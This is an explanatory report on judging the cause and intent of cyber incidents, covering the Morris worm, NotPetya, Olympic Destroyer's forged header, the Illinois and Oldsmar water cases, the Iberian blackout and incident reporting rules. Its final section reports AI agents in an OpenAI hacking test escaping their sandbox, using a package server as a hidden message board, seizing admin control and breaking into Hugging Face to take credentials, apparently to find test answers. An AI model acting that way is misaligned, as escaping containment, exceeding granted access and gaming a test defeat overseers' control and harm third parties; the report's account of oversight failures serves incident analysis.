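Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat the target as a clue to the kind of intruder. Stolen credit card numbers suggest organised criminals, while stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. But attackers also hit people they had no interest in. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, somebody sent emails with malicious attachments to companies connected with the Games. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, an analysis on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, a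 Slovak wood company also received one because the attackers had carelessly collected addresses ending in sk.com, a Korean company's domain.

The effort put into an intrusion may be better evidence about the intruder's organisation than about the target. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a group that uses an elaborate tool for minor spying probably doesn't care much about efficiency, and that one that breaks into the same place twice may be a large organisation with confused orders.

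Some forms of concealment are more informative than others. Intruders commonly encrypt stolen files so that automated defences won't recognise them as they leave the network. Changing the times in a log is harder and rarer, so it is better evidence of how much the intruder fears an investigation. Because concealment takes effort, an investigator who counts concealment and effort as independent findings will overstate the strength of the evidence.

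Persistence is the strongest evidence of intent when someone had to decide to continue. After researchers exposed an espionage campaign called NetTraveler, its operators moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on. A forgotten program could not have made that move, though a security firm hired for a long exercise might also switch servers when the defenders block one.

An attacker who shows restraint may still intend sabotage. Richard Clarke, a former US counter-terrorism official, thought that the way Stuxnet checked its target had the feel of work supervised by Washington lawyers, yet its makers wanted to break centrifuges. Gain is the weakest of the six kinds of evidence, because people can benefit from an incident they didn't cause. CrowdStrike's competitors could hope for new customers after the July 2024 outage, though they had nothing to do with it.

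The harm an intruder causes is an unreliable guide to what they intended. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a minor power cut, which could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or a mistake by an intruder who was only exploring the network.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres across the United States. The Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), describes a program that he designed to spread widely but use little computing time, so that it wouldn't disrupt people's use of the computers. Before copying itself onto a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there, because several copies together could slow the computer down and crash it.

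Morris feared that programmers would block the worm by making their computers always answer yes to this check, so he made it copy itself anyway at every seventh yes. People typically shut their computers down every week or two, which deleted the copies on them. Seven yes answers produced one new copy, so once the worm had reached most computers, the number of copies could stay level only if each copy got about seven yes answers before a shutdown deleted it. A copy that got 70 would produce ten more, and each of those could do the same. Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that already had it.

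Morris deliberately released the worm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide its origin. He argued that he had only exceeded his permission, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court disagreed, because the worm exploited program flaws and guessed passwords to enter computers on which he had no account.

Morris's aim is harder to establish. The court describes it as showing how poor network security was. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* cites a 2013 Washington Post headline that says he was trying to build the first botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The PC Gamer article found no public comment by Morris on the worm since his trial. The concealment and the one-in-seven rule fit either aim. On both accounts, the crashes were a failure, because they exposed the worm and made the computers useless to him.

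Morris's code also shows that he foresaw the danger, though he misjudged its size. He would not have needed the check for existing copies unless he knew that extra copies could crash a computer. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but these arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. This attempt is weaker evidence of his intent than the check, because someone who wanted the damage might also have panicked and tried to stop it.

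The court held that the law required Morris to have intended the unauthorised access but not the damage, so it did not have to decide whether he meant to cause the crashes. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The crashes were probably an accident, but the worm was still an attack because Morris meant to enter other people's computers.

### NotPetya's ransom note

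On 27 June 2017 the malware NotPetya began locking computers around the world and demanding payment. Ukraine was apparently the worst affected. In similar ransomware, the screen shows each victim an installation ID that contains information about the decryption key. The victim pays and sends in the ID, and the attackers use their own secret key to recover the decryption key from it.

The installation ID in NotPetya's ransom note was random data. Securelist's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* concluded that the attackers could not use it to unlock anything and had probably wanted destruction rather than money. A wiper is malware meant to destroy data. Suiche's *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* independently reached the same conclusion and called the ransom demand a lure for the media.

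Some of Securelist's readers were not convinced. One suggested that the ID might be a reference number that the attackers could match to a key on a list. That would work only if the malware had also sent them the keys. The same reader found Suiche's argument better because it was based on the malware destroying essential data.

Another possibility was incompetence. Grooten (2017), in *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain*, warned that malware authors make mistakes, sometimes very odd ones, and that many people had quickly decided who would want to do this to Ukraine. He recalled that earlier that year, researchers had expected some leaked Windows exploits to use unknown flaws, and several reported that the exploits worked on fully updated computers. They were so eager to prove it that they hadn't noticed their own computers lacked a recent update.

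The attackers' uneven effort is evidence against incompetence. They got in through the update system of a Ukrainian tax program and gave the malware several ways to spread, but for payment they relied on a fixed Bitcoin address and an email address that its provider soon blocked. People who wanted money would probably have worked harder on collecting it. The attack could still have been a botched robbery if a capable group had carelessly copied somebody else's ransom screen.

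More than three years later, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), the attacks were meant to support Russian efforts to destabilise Ukraine, among other aims. The Department notes that these are accusations, not proven facts.

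Even if the Department's allegations are true, the officers may not have had the same aim for every victim. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost critical systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week. The Department does not claim that the officers singled it out. But people who release self-spreading malware can foresee that it will reach computers they did not choose, so the harm to the hospitals was foreseeable even if nobody wanted it.

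### A security test reported to the FBI

In August 2018 the security company Lookout found a newly registered website that imitated the login page of NGP VAN, a contractor that manages voter data for the US Democratic Party. This looked like phishing, in which attackers trick people into typing their passwords into a fake page. The Democratic National Committee (DNC) called in the FBI.

A technology company had built the phishing page for the Michigan Democratic Party to test how well Democrats protected their data, according to PBS's *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (2018). Bob Lord, the DNC's security chief, called it "an unauthorized test, not an attack". Gizmodo's *DNC Now Says ‘Hacking Attempt’ Was Just a Phishing Test* reports that the Michigan party's chairman admitted a "misstep".

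Both descriptions can be true because the Michigan party and the DNC are technically separate organisations, as Axios notes in *Feared DNC hack was actually a security test* (2018). The Michigan party had authorised the test, but the DNC and its suppliers had not. Responders therefore need to ask who gave permission and whether they had the authority to give it.

Examining the fake page could not have shown what was intended, because its target, disguise and preparation all resembled those of a real attack, as they should in a good test. The people who had ordered the test had the useful evidence. Testers can prevent such alarms by telling one trusted person at each organisation whose systems or name they plan to use. Responders who hear that an intrusion is a test should confirm it through a phone number they already have, since a real intruder can make the same claim.

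### Three levels of attribution

Investigators can judge the aim of an attack more easily when they know who carried it out. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as work on three levels, each with its own questions, and reject the idea that it either succeeds or fails.

At the technical level, analysts work out how the intruders got in and what their code did, using logs, malware and network records. At the operational level, they combine these findings with other information to build a profile of the attacker and compare rival explanations. Stuxnet's makers, for example, needed centrifuges like Iran's to test their code, which excluded most suspects. At the strategic level, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

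Investigators usually become less certain as they move from one level of analysis to the next. A log may show how an intruder entered, but code rarely reveals a motive, so investigators increasingly rely on judgement. Rid and Buchanan make an exception for some crimes, where the financial motive is easy to recognise.

Using more kinds of sources helps most at the upper levels. When intruders stole data from the US Defense Department and other agencies in the late 1990s, investigators supplemented the computer evidence with intercepted communications, informants and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Private companies rarely have such sources.

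Analysis at one level can also bias analysis at another. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and, out of prejudice, assume that Iran ordered it. A leader who asks for evidence against the favoured explanation may catch this assumption, but one who has already announced a culprit will probably encourage it.

Rid and Buchanan, drawing on interviews and published cases, write that the most convincing published evidence came from intruders who made a mistake or did not consider the traces their methods would leave. Such evidence shows how attribution can succeed, but not how often it fails. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that states have since become better at attribution, though the work remains tedious.

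### Planted clues in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware shut down display screens and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer and soon disagreed about who made it. One company saw links to Chinese groups, another saw similarities to North Korean malware, and press reports blamed Russia.

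The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a group that researchers associate with North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a block of data called a Rich header to most Windows programs, which lists the tools that built the program and how many parts each contributed. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus, and Kaspersky found no other match among the files it knew.

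Some of its analysts were still doubtful. Lazarus had no obvious reason to disrupt the ceremony, which the North Korean leader's sister attended. The malware's methods also didn't match the group's. Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, but this malware used "123".

They therefore compared the header with the code, as a second Securelist article explains. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools. But the code referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with a startup routine that only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, they got a completely different header, which showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file.

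Another copy of the wiper supported this. It had a genuine header and, if its timestamp is correct, was created after the attack had begun. It also shut computers down at once instead of waiting an hour. Kaspersky's analysts think the attackers made it in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

If others can copy a clue that matches only one suspect, the clue may be almost as probable when that suspect is innocent, so its likelihood ratio may be much lower than it seems. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers can easily fake working hours and language settings too. The best check is to compare the clue with something the forger would have had to change as well, as Kaspersky's analysts did with the code.

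Exposing the forgery weakened the case against Lazarus but did not identify the real attackers. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers used the same internet services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, and then wondered whether someone was trying to frame Sofacy. Prosecutors accused GRU officers of this attack too in the 2020 indictment and called the North Korean trail a failed "false flag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. Researchers at the technology company Cisco had noticed a resemblance to NotPetya early on. If the charges are right, the resemblance pointed to the right people, but it was weak evidence because the shared commands were public and the surrounding code differed.

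The attackers clearly wanted to cause disruption. They started the worm a couple of hours before the ceremony, and at one ski resort they chose the server that ran the lifts and gates. Their restraint is harder to explain, because they had administrators' accounts and could have destroyed much more. Kaspersky suggested that they might have been showing their power, testing the worm or studying how researchers react to false clues. The Justice Department alleges that the attack was retaliation for the ban on Russia's team, which would explain the choice of target but not the limited damage. Haste might explain part of it, since the malware overwrote only the beginning of large files, which is quick and can be enough to make them unusable.

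### Intrusions made for defence

Knowing who broke into a network does not always reveal why. Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that governments sometimes break into foreign networks to protect themselves, and that the other side is unlikely to see the intrusion as defensive. In an interview with Sebenius (2017), he gave the example of the United States hacking Chinese hackers in the 2000s to learn how they worked and improve its defences.

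Such an intrusion can show a defender which targets and tools the other side is preparing, and so help the defender develop countermeasures, according to a review of the book in Lawfare. But the software used for spying can also be used to attack, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6*. A government that finds this software may therefore expect an attack and respond with intrusions of its own, which then alarm the first government. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

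The aim may also be conditional. A state may enter another's power network so that it could cause a blackout in a war, while hoping never to do so. Then there is no simple answer to whether harm was the aim, and the intruder's government may not have decided.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma* lists three things likely to sway leaders who discover an intrusion: how much they trust the other state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they consider intrusions in general. Trust can work like a base rate if it rests on past behaviour, and the choice of network is evidence about the intruder's aim, but a general fear of intrusions is not evidence about this particular intruder.

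Some scholars think the line between offence and defence is sharper than this. A reply to one of them in War on the Rocks argues that, although antivirus software is purely defensive, the distinction fails for national hacking operations. The target can still help show whether an operation is defensive. Spying on foreign hackers' computers has an obvious defensive use, while altering a chemical plant's safety controllers, as the makers of Triton tried to do, is very hard to explain as defence.

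### When the effects matter more

The immediate response to an attack does not depend on the attacker's motive. A flood does the same damage to a village whether or not the attacker wanted it. Isolating infected computers, closing the way in, restoring service and looking after people depend on what has happened and what the intruder can still reach. The administrators who had to remove Morris's worm would have done the same work if he had meant to crash their computers.

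Some decisions that seem to depend on the attackers' motive can be made without knowing it. NotPetya's victims, for example, had to decide whether to pay the ransom. Grooten pointed out that paying was unlikely to recover their files, whether the attackers had broken the decryption deliberately or by mistake.

The objection fails if defenders count only the damage already done. Rid and Buchanan note that organisations often ignore an intrusion, or investigate it only partly, if it caused no obvious harm. But an intruder who has gained control of a safety system may not have caused any harm yet. Defenders who set motives aside therefore have to judge both the intruder's access and the effects so far.

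Motive matters more when defenders have to predict what comes next. If an intruder seems to be a spy, a team might watch for a few days to learn what the spy is after, but if the intruder may be a saboteur, the same delay could give them time to destroy the plant's equipment. Someone who wanted to harm a particular company is also more likely to return than someone whose worm reached it by chance.

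Courts and governments need answers about intent and identity that operators can do without. US prosecutors could convict Morris without proving that he meant to cause the crashes, but the charges against the GRU officers include intentional damage, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Rid and Buchanan point out that nearly every legal, diplomatic or military response also requires knowing who the offender is, and they warn that political events may force a decision before investigators have finished.

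## Reporting a verdict while it is still uncertain

Other people besides governments need an answer before investigators have finished. Customers of a failed service have to decide whether to reconnect to it, and operators of similar plants whether to search their own networks. An insurer may want to send its own experts before evidence is lost. These groups don't all need the same answer. Residents near a water plant mainly want to know whether they can drink the water, and staff can often tell them that from measurements long before anyone knows why a pump stopped.

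### What the law requires, and when

The NIS2 Directive (European Union, 2022) is a law on the cybersecurity of services such as energy, water, transport and health care. Under Article 23, an organisation must send an early warning to the national authority or the country's computer security incident response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning must indicate, where applicable, "whether the significant incident is suspected of being caused by unlawful or malicious acts".

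The organisation then has to send a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident. According to a guide by the vendor Norppa, the notification contains a first assessment of the severity and impact, along with any technical traces of an intruder. The final report, which gives the root cause, is due a month after the notification. An incident counts as significant because of the disruption, loss or damage it can cause, so organisations have to report serious accidents too.

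The directive sets no threshold for suspicion. The responders at the invented water plant had good reason to act on a 24% probability of an attack, so they could hardly claim to suspect nothing. They could report the suspicion to the authority and add that they think an accident is more likely.

The United States does not yet have a general reporting duty for critical infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the duty it creates takes effect only when the cybersecurity agency CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed the September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the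 rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still under way on 11 November.

Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, an organisation would have 72 hours to report an incident after it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The duty covers only events that endanger computers or data "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Most accidents would therefore fall outside it, and an American operator would have to judge the cause of an incident to know whether to report it.

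Suppose a plant's pumps stop at 09:00 on Monday, and the operator sees at once that this is serious. At noon on Wednesday, engineers find that a controller contains code none of them wrote.

| | EU rules | Proposed US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tuesday, 09:00 | None |
| Main notification | Thursday, 09:00 | Saturday, 12:00 |
| Root cause | One month after the notification | In supplemental reports, as new information comes in |
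| If the engineers had found a worn bearing instead | Same deadlines | Probably no report |

The American approach gives engineers time to investigate before they report. But an operator who never checks whether someone attacked the plant may never form the belief that triggers the duty to report, so the approach also gives operators a reason not to check. The word "reasonably" should limit this, since a regulator can ask what a careful operator would have concluded from the same logs.

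### Three verdicts that sound alike

Responders writing to a deadline can easily claim more than they know. Three common verdicts sound similar but require different work:

| Verdict | What it means | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of an attack | Responders searched and found nothing | A search of named systems over a stated period, in records that would probably have shown an attack |
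| Evidence against an attack | Responders found something that would be surprising in an attack | A measurement that an intruder could not have altered, or a test that a fault would pass and an attack would fail |
| Cause found | Responders can explain the failure from its origin to its effects | A demonstration that the supposed cause produces the failure, and an account of how that cause arose |

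An organisation can truthfully say that it has no evidence of an attack even if it never looked for one, so responders should say what they searched. For example, if they write that they compared the programs in all 12 controllers with trusted copies and found no differences, a reader can see that nobody has yet checked the sensors' calibration.

Evidence against an attack has to come from something investigators found. Suppose a pump's motor burns out, and a power meter outside the plant's network shows that the motor drew more and more current over three weeks while the pump ran on its normal schedule. A worn bearing would cause that rise. An intruder who repeatedly switched the pump on and off would have left a very different record.

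"Cause found" can also mislead because a cause may itself have a cause. An engineer at Natanz who found a cracked rotor would have correctly explained why the centrifuge stopped, but would still have needed to investigate why the rotor cracked. On the day of its outage, CrowdStrike knew which file was crashing its customers' machines and denied that it was an attack, but it did not publish its full analysis of the defect until August. A responder who claims to have found the cause should say how far back they have traced it.

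### The Illinois water pump

On 8 November 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, Illinois, called in a computer repairman while investigating a failed pump. The repairman read the logs of the district's SCADA system, the computers from which staff monitor and control the equipment. He saw that in June somebody had connected from a Russian internet address. The username of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system, appeared next to the address (Zetter 2011, *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*).

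The district passed this on to the Environmental Protection Agency, and from there it reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police and federal agencies share information. On 10 November the centre issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". According to the report, an intruder from Russia had switched the SCADA system on and off until the pump burned out. The centre assumed that hackers had stolen Mimlitz's password. The report leaked, and journalists presented the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

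The supposed Russian hacker was Mimlitz. He had been on holiday in Russia with his family when someone from the water district called him and asked him to look at some data. He logged in, read the charts and gave his advice without mentioning where he was, and by his account he changed nothing.

The investigators had not phoned the contractor to ask whether the login was his. If he had said yes, the main evidence for an attack would have been gone, and if he had said no, somebody else had his password and an attack was much more likely. He could have lied, but the district could have checked his story because one of its own people had asked him to log in.

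Another weakness in the report, independent of Mimlitz's account, was that the login took place five months before the pump failed. Anyone who searches months of logs after a breakdown will probably find something odd. Mimlitz told Zetter that nothing in the logs showed anyone switching the system on and off. The report also mentioned "glitches" in the remote access system before the failure, which Mimlitz blamed on an old computer and on network changes by another contractor.

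ICS-CERT, the federal team that responds to incidents in industrial control systems, heard of the report on 16 November and sent people to the plant. A week later it published the *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011). ICS-CERT and the FBI had found "no evidence of a cyber intrusion". They also concluded, more firmly, that there had been no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. Analysis of why the pump failed was still going on, but the agencies could withdraw the claim of an attack without waiting for the result.

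Mimlitz later said the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical failure. His company had helped build the system, so he had a reason to favor that explanation, but the federal investigators had already found no evidence of an intrusion in the same logs.

The Illinois State Police and the Department of Homeland Security blamed each other for the report. According to Associated Press (2011), the centre had meant its reports as raw, inconclusive information. But the report's title described an intrusion, and readers had no reason to treat that as a guess. Joe Weiss, the security consultant who made the report public, asked how the department could have failed to say the information was preliminary.

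### Doubts about the Oldsmar attack

On 5 February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that somebody had raised the lye setting from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. He had quickly changed it back. Plants use small amounts of lye to control the water's acidity. Three days later Bob Gualtieri, the county sheriff, announced that the plant had been the target of a cyberattack. KPBS (2021) reported his view that it was clearly the work of someone trying to harm others, although he had no suspect and didn't know whether the intruder was in the United States.

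In the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), Al Braithwaite, then the city manager, says the detectives had little evidence. He says they learned that five of the plant's computers had remote access for a consultant, and assumed that an attacker had used it. Remote access made an attack possible, but the plant would also have had it if an employee had mistyped a number.

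The federal advisory that month, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, hedged the wrong claim. It presented the intrusion by "unidentified cyber actors" as fact and used the word "likely" only for how they got in. A reader would have concluded that investigators had established the intrusion but not the method.

Water-ISAC, an information-sharing group for water utilities, raised the possibility of human error early on. Someone meaning to change 100 to 110 might have typed 110 in front of the two old zeros and forgotten to delete them, producing 11,000, exactly the reported figure. An attacker could have picked the same number but had no particular reason to, so the match is evidence of a slip, though only modest evidence because Water-ISAC came up with the explanation after seeing the number.

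In 2023 Braithwaite told a conference that the FBI had concluded the attack "didn't happen", and that its leading theory was that the operator who reported the change had caused it himself by "banging on his keyboard". The FBI itself said only that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, which could also be true if an intruder had left too few traces. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* mentions a remote login that an employee reportedly saw at about 8 a.m., more than five hours before the change. Other staff often connected remotely, so the login may have been harmless, but nobody has publicly said whose it was. An operator's mistake is the more probable explanation, but the published evidence doesn't establish it, and in April 2023 the sheriff's office still described its case as open.

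The correction took far longer than the announcement. If Braithwaite is right that the FBI investigated for four months, it had its answer in about June 2021, but it made no public statement until April 2023, after journalists asked about his remarks. In the meantime, CISA's director had cited Oldsmar in Congress to support a $1 billion grant programme, and an Environmental Protection Agency official had cited it when announcing new rules for water plants. Better security may have been worth the money anyway, but officials had argued for it using a case that the FBI could not confirm. Whoever publishes an early verdict should also say who will update it and when.

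Officials in Oldsmar also said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers, and that alarms would have detected the change in acidity first. This was what residents needed to know, and it did not depend on whether an intruder or an employee had changed the setting.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power plants in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. The failure spread across mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, and restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

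Many people wondered about sabotage. The next day the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said it had found no intrusion into its control systems. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez would not rule out any explanation, and a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. These positions were compatible because Red Eléctrica could speak only for its own control systems. Other companies run the power plants, and an intruder in their systems could also have disconnected generators.

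#### The search for an intruder

A committee set up by the Spanish government examined the digital systems separately from the electrical events. It looked for intrusions at power companies and the grid operator. In June 2025 it reported that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack but had found security weaknesses.

ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, published the first findings of its own technical investigation in October 2025. Its chair, Damian Cortinas, said then that nothing in them pointed to a cyberattack, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*. His remark was weak evidence against an attack at the time. The report covered the state of the grid and the sequence of events, but the investigators were still missing data and had not explained some losses of generation. An attacker's command could have caused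 one of those losses.

#### The electrical cause

The same October report identified a voltage surge as the immediate cause but did not examine what triggered it (Insurance Journal, 2025). High voltage can spread a failure on its own. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. If they were helping to hold it down, it then rises further and more of them disconnect.

In March 2026 a panel of 49 experts, including regulators, published the final report. The panel's chairs came from two grid operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations in the grid, differences in how operators regulated voltage, rapid cuts in output and disconnections of generators in Spain, and gaps in the control of reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work, but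 it affects the voltage. Cortinas called the blackout a "perfect storm" with no single cause, Euronews (2026) reported.

The electrical explanation makes an attack much less likely but does not rule one out. The weaknesses in voltage control can account for the collapse without an attack, and the separate search of the computers found no intruder. However, a voltage record can look the same whether a generator disconnected automatically or an intruder disconnected it. A careful report would state separately that investigators know how the grid failed and that they have found no evidence that a cyberattack started it. If somebody later discovers malware at a power plant, the second statement will need correcting, but much of the electrical analysis may still hold.

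The final report came almost 11 months after the blackout. A company that has to report a root cause under NIS2 a month after its notification may well not know the cause by then, and if it doesn't, it should say so.

### What the verdict is worth to an insurer

Many cyber insurance policies distinguish between security failures, where an attack stops the policyholder's computers, and system failures, where the computers stop for another reason. Some policies cover only security failures, and others pay less for system failures. Suppose an outage costs a company $4 million, and its policy pays up to $10 million for a security failure but only $1 million for a system failure. Calling the outage an attack is then worth $3 million to the company. After the CrowdStrike outage, a customer insured only against security failures would have had trouble claiming anything, because nobody had attacked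 it.

A claim for an attack can also go unpaid, since policies commonly exclude acts of war. NotPetya disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck in 2017. Merck's insurers refused to pay under its property policies, arguing that the malware was a hostile or warlike act by Russia. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and the parties settled the following year. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had already announced a stricter rule in August 2022. It requires cyber policies sold or renewed there since 31 March 2023 to exclude some government-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Whether such a policy pays can therefore depend on who carried out the attack as well as whether there was one.

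Courts generally expect the policyholder to prove that the policy covers a loss, and the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. If the cause remains as uncertain as it did at Oldsmar, a company may be unable to show that it suffered a security failure. An insurer may have just as much trouble proving that a foreign government was responsible.

Responders shouldn't fit their verdict to the insurance policy, but they should expect lawyers to read what they write. An engineer who writes "Russian attack" in an early email because of one login from a Russian IP address has given the insurer an argument for refusing to pay. Recording the address, the account and the time of the login is safer and more accurate.

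### A model statement

The centre in Illinois could have warned other utilities on 10 November 2011 without announcing an attack. The statement below uses what the water district knew then and assumes that nobody had yet examined the pump or its recent commands. The 90% is a rough judgement, but a number is still useful because one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 95%. The statement could serve as an early warning under a rule like the one in NIS2, because it reports a suspicion and how weak that suspicion is.

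> A pump at a water district in central Illinois has failed, but customers still have water. We think an ordinary breakdown is the most likely explanation, with a probability of about 90%, because pumps often break down and we know of no command that could have damaged this one. We have not ruled out an attack. A repairman read the control system's logs and found a login from a Russian internet address in June, five months before the failure, under a contractor's username. We have not yet asked the contractor whether he made it, and nobody has examined the pump or the commands it received in the days before it failed. If the contractor says the login was not his, or if we find commands that nobody at the district can explain, we will treat this as a suspected attack. If he confirms the login and the commands look normal, we will withdraw the suspicion. We are calling him today and will send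 an update by noon tomorrow, whatever he tells us.

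## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into part of its production systems. The company runs a website where people share AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents carried out the whole intrusion on their own. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line or a browser. Hugging Face did not know who operated the agents or which model they ran on, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

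Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. During an internal test of hacking skill, they had escaped a closed test environment, broken into Hugging Face's systems and taken credentials and private data, apparently because they expected to find the test's answers there.

For several days, both companies had been investigating the same agents without knowing it. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

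| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Responders trace an alert to a hacking test and let the test run |
| 4 to 6 July | | A server fails; responders find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into production systems | Nobody notices |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
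| 17 July | | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads responders to stop the test |
| 20 July | Staff recognise credentials that OpenAI asks them to revoke | Responders conclude that the two incidents are probably the same |
| 21 July | | The company says publicly that its models were responsible |

### The signals OpenAI missed

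The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the most its models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access, to contain them. An internal server supplied any software packages they needed.

The first warning came around 26 May, about six weeks before the break-in, when an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board for agents. The team also saw cases of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.

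On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were exchanging messages through the package server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

Scanning would be alarming on an office computer, but agents in a hacking test may scan a network whether or not the test is under control, so the alert had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The message board should have counted for more, because the server was meant to supply software. The responders had worked out who was scanning, but also needed to ask whether those agents had permission for what they were doing.

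Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the package server unavailable. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed somebody had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had built a replacement, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet through the new server.

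OpenAI's repair closed one route, but the same kind of agents went back to the same kind of task and found another. Replacing a tampered floodgate sensor has the same weakness. OpenAI started these agents again itself, whereas defenders in an ordinary intrusion may have to wait for the intruder to return.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or what it meant. The responders on 27 June had already found it, and another team had seen signs of it in May. The people deciding whether to resume the tests therefore lacked information they needed and that others at the company already had.

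All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, possibly by coincidence. The agents also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. It is now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If OpenAI applies these rules as written, findings like those of 27 June should reach someone authorised to stop the test.

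#### The customer's question

By 17 July, OpenAI had known for almost two weeks that its agents had taken over an internal server. It also knew from Hugging Face's disclosure that somebody's AI agents, apparently running on a tool for security research, had broken in there. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, but only to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.)

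The connection is easier to see in hindsight. Many organisations run agents, and OpenAI believed it had repaired the weakness. Even so, it would have taken little effort to ask Hugging Face for the addresses and account names it had found, and OpenAI could then have searched its own logs for them.

### How the investigations met

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research systems.

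Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the activity that triggered it had played no part in the break-in, and some of that activity came from a different internal model. The discovery therefore depended partly on luck, as Stuxnet's had. If the agents had not misbehaved after 13 July, this alert would not have led anyone at OpenAI to investigate.

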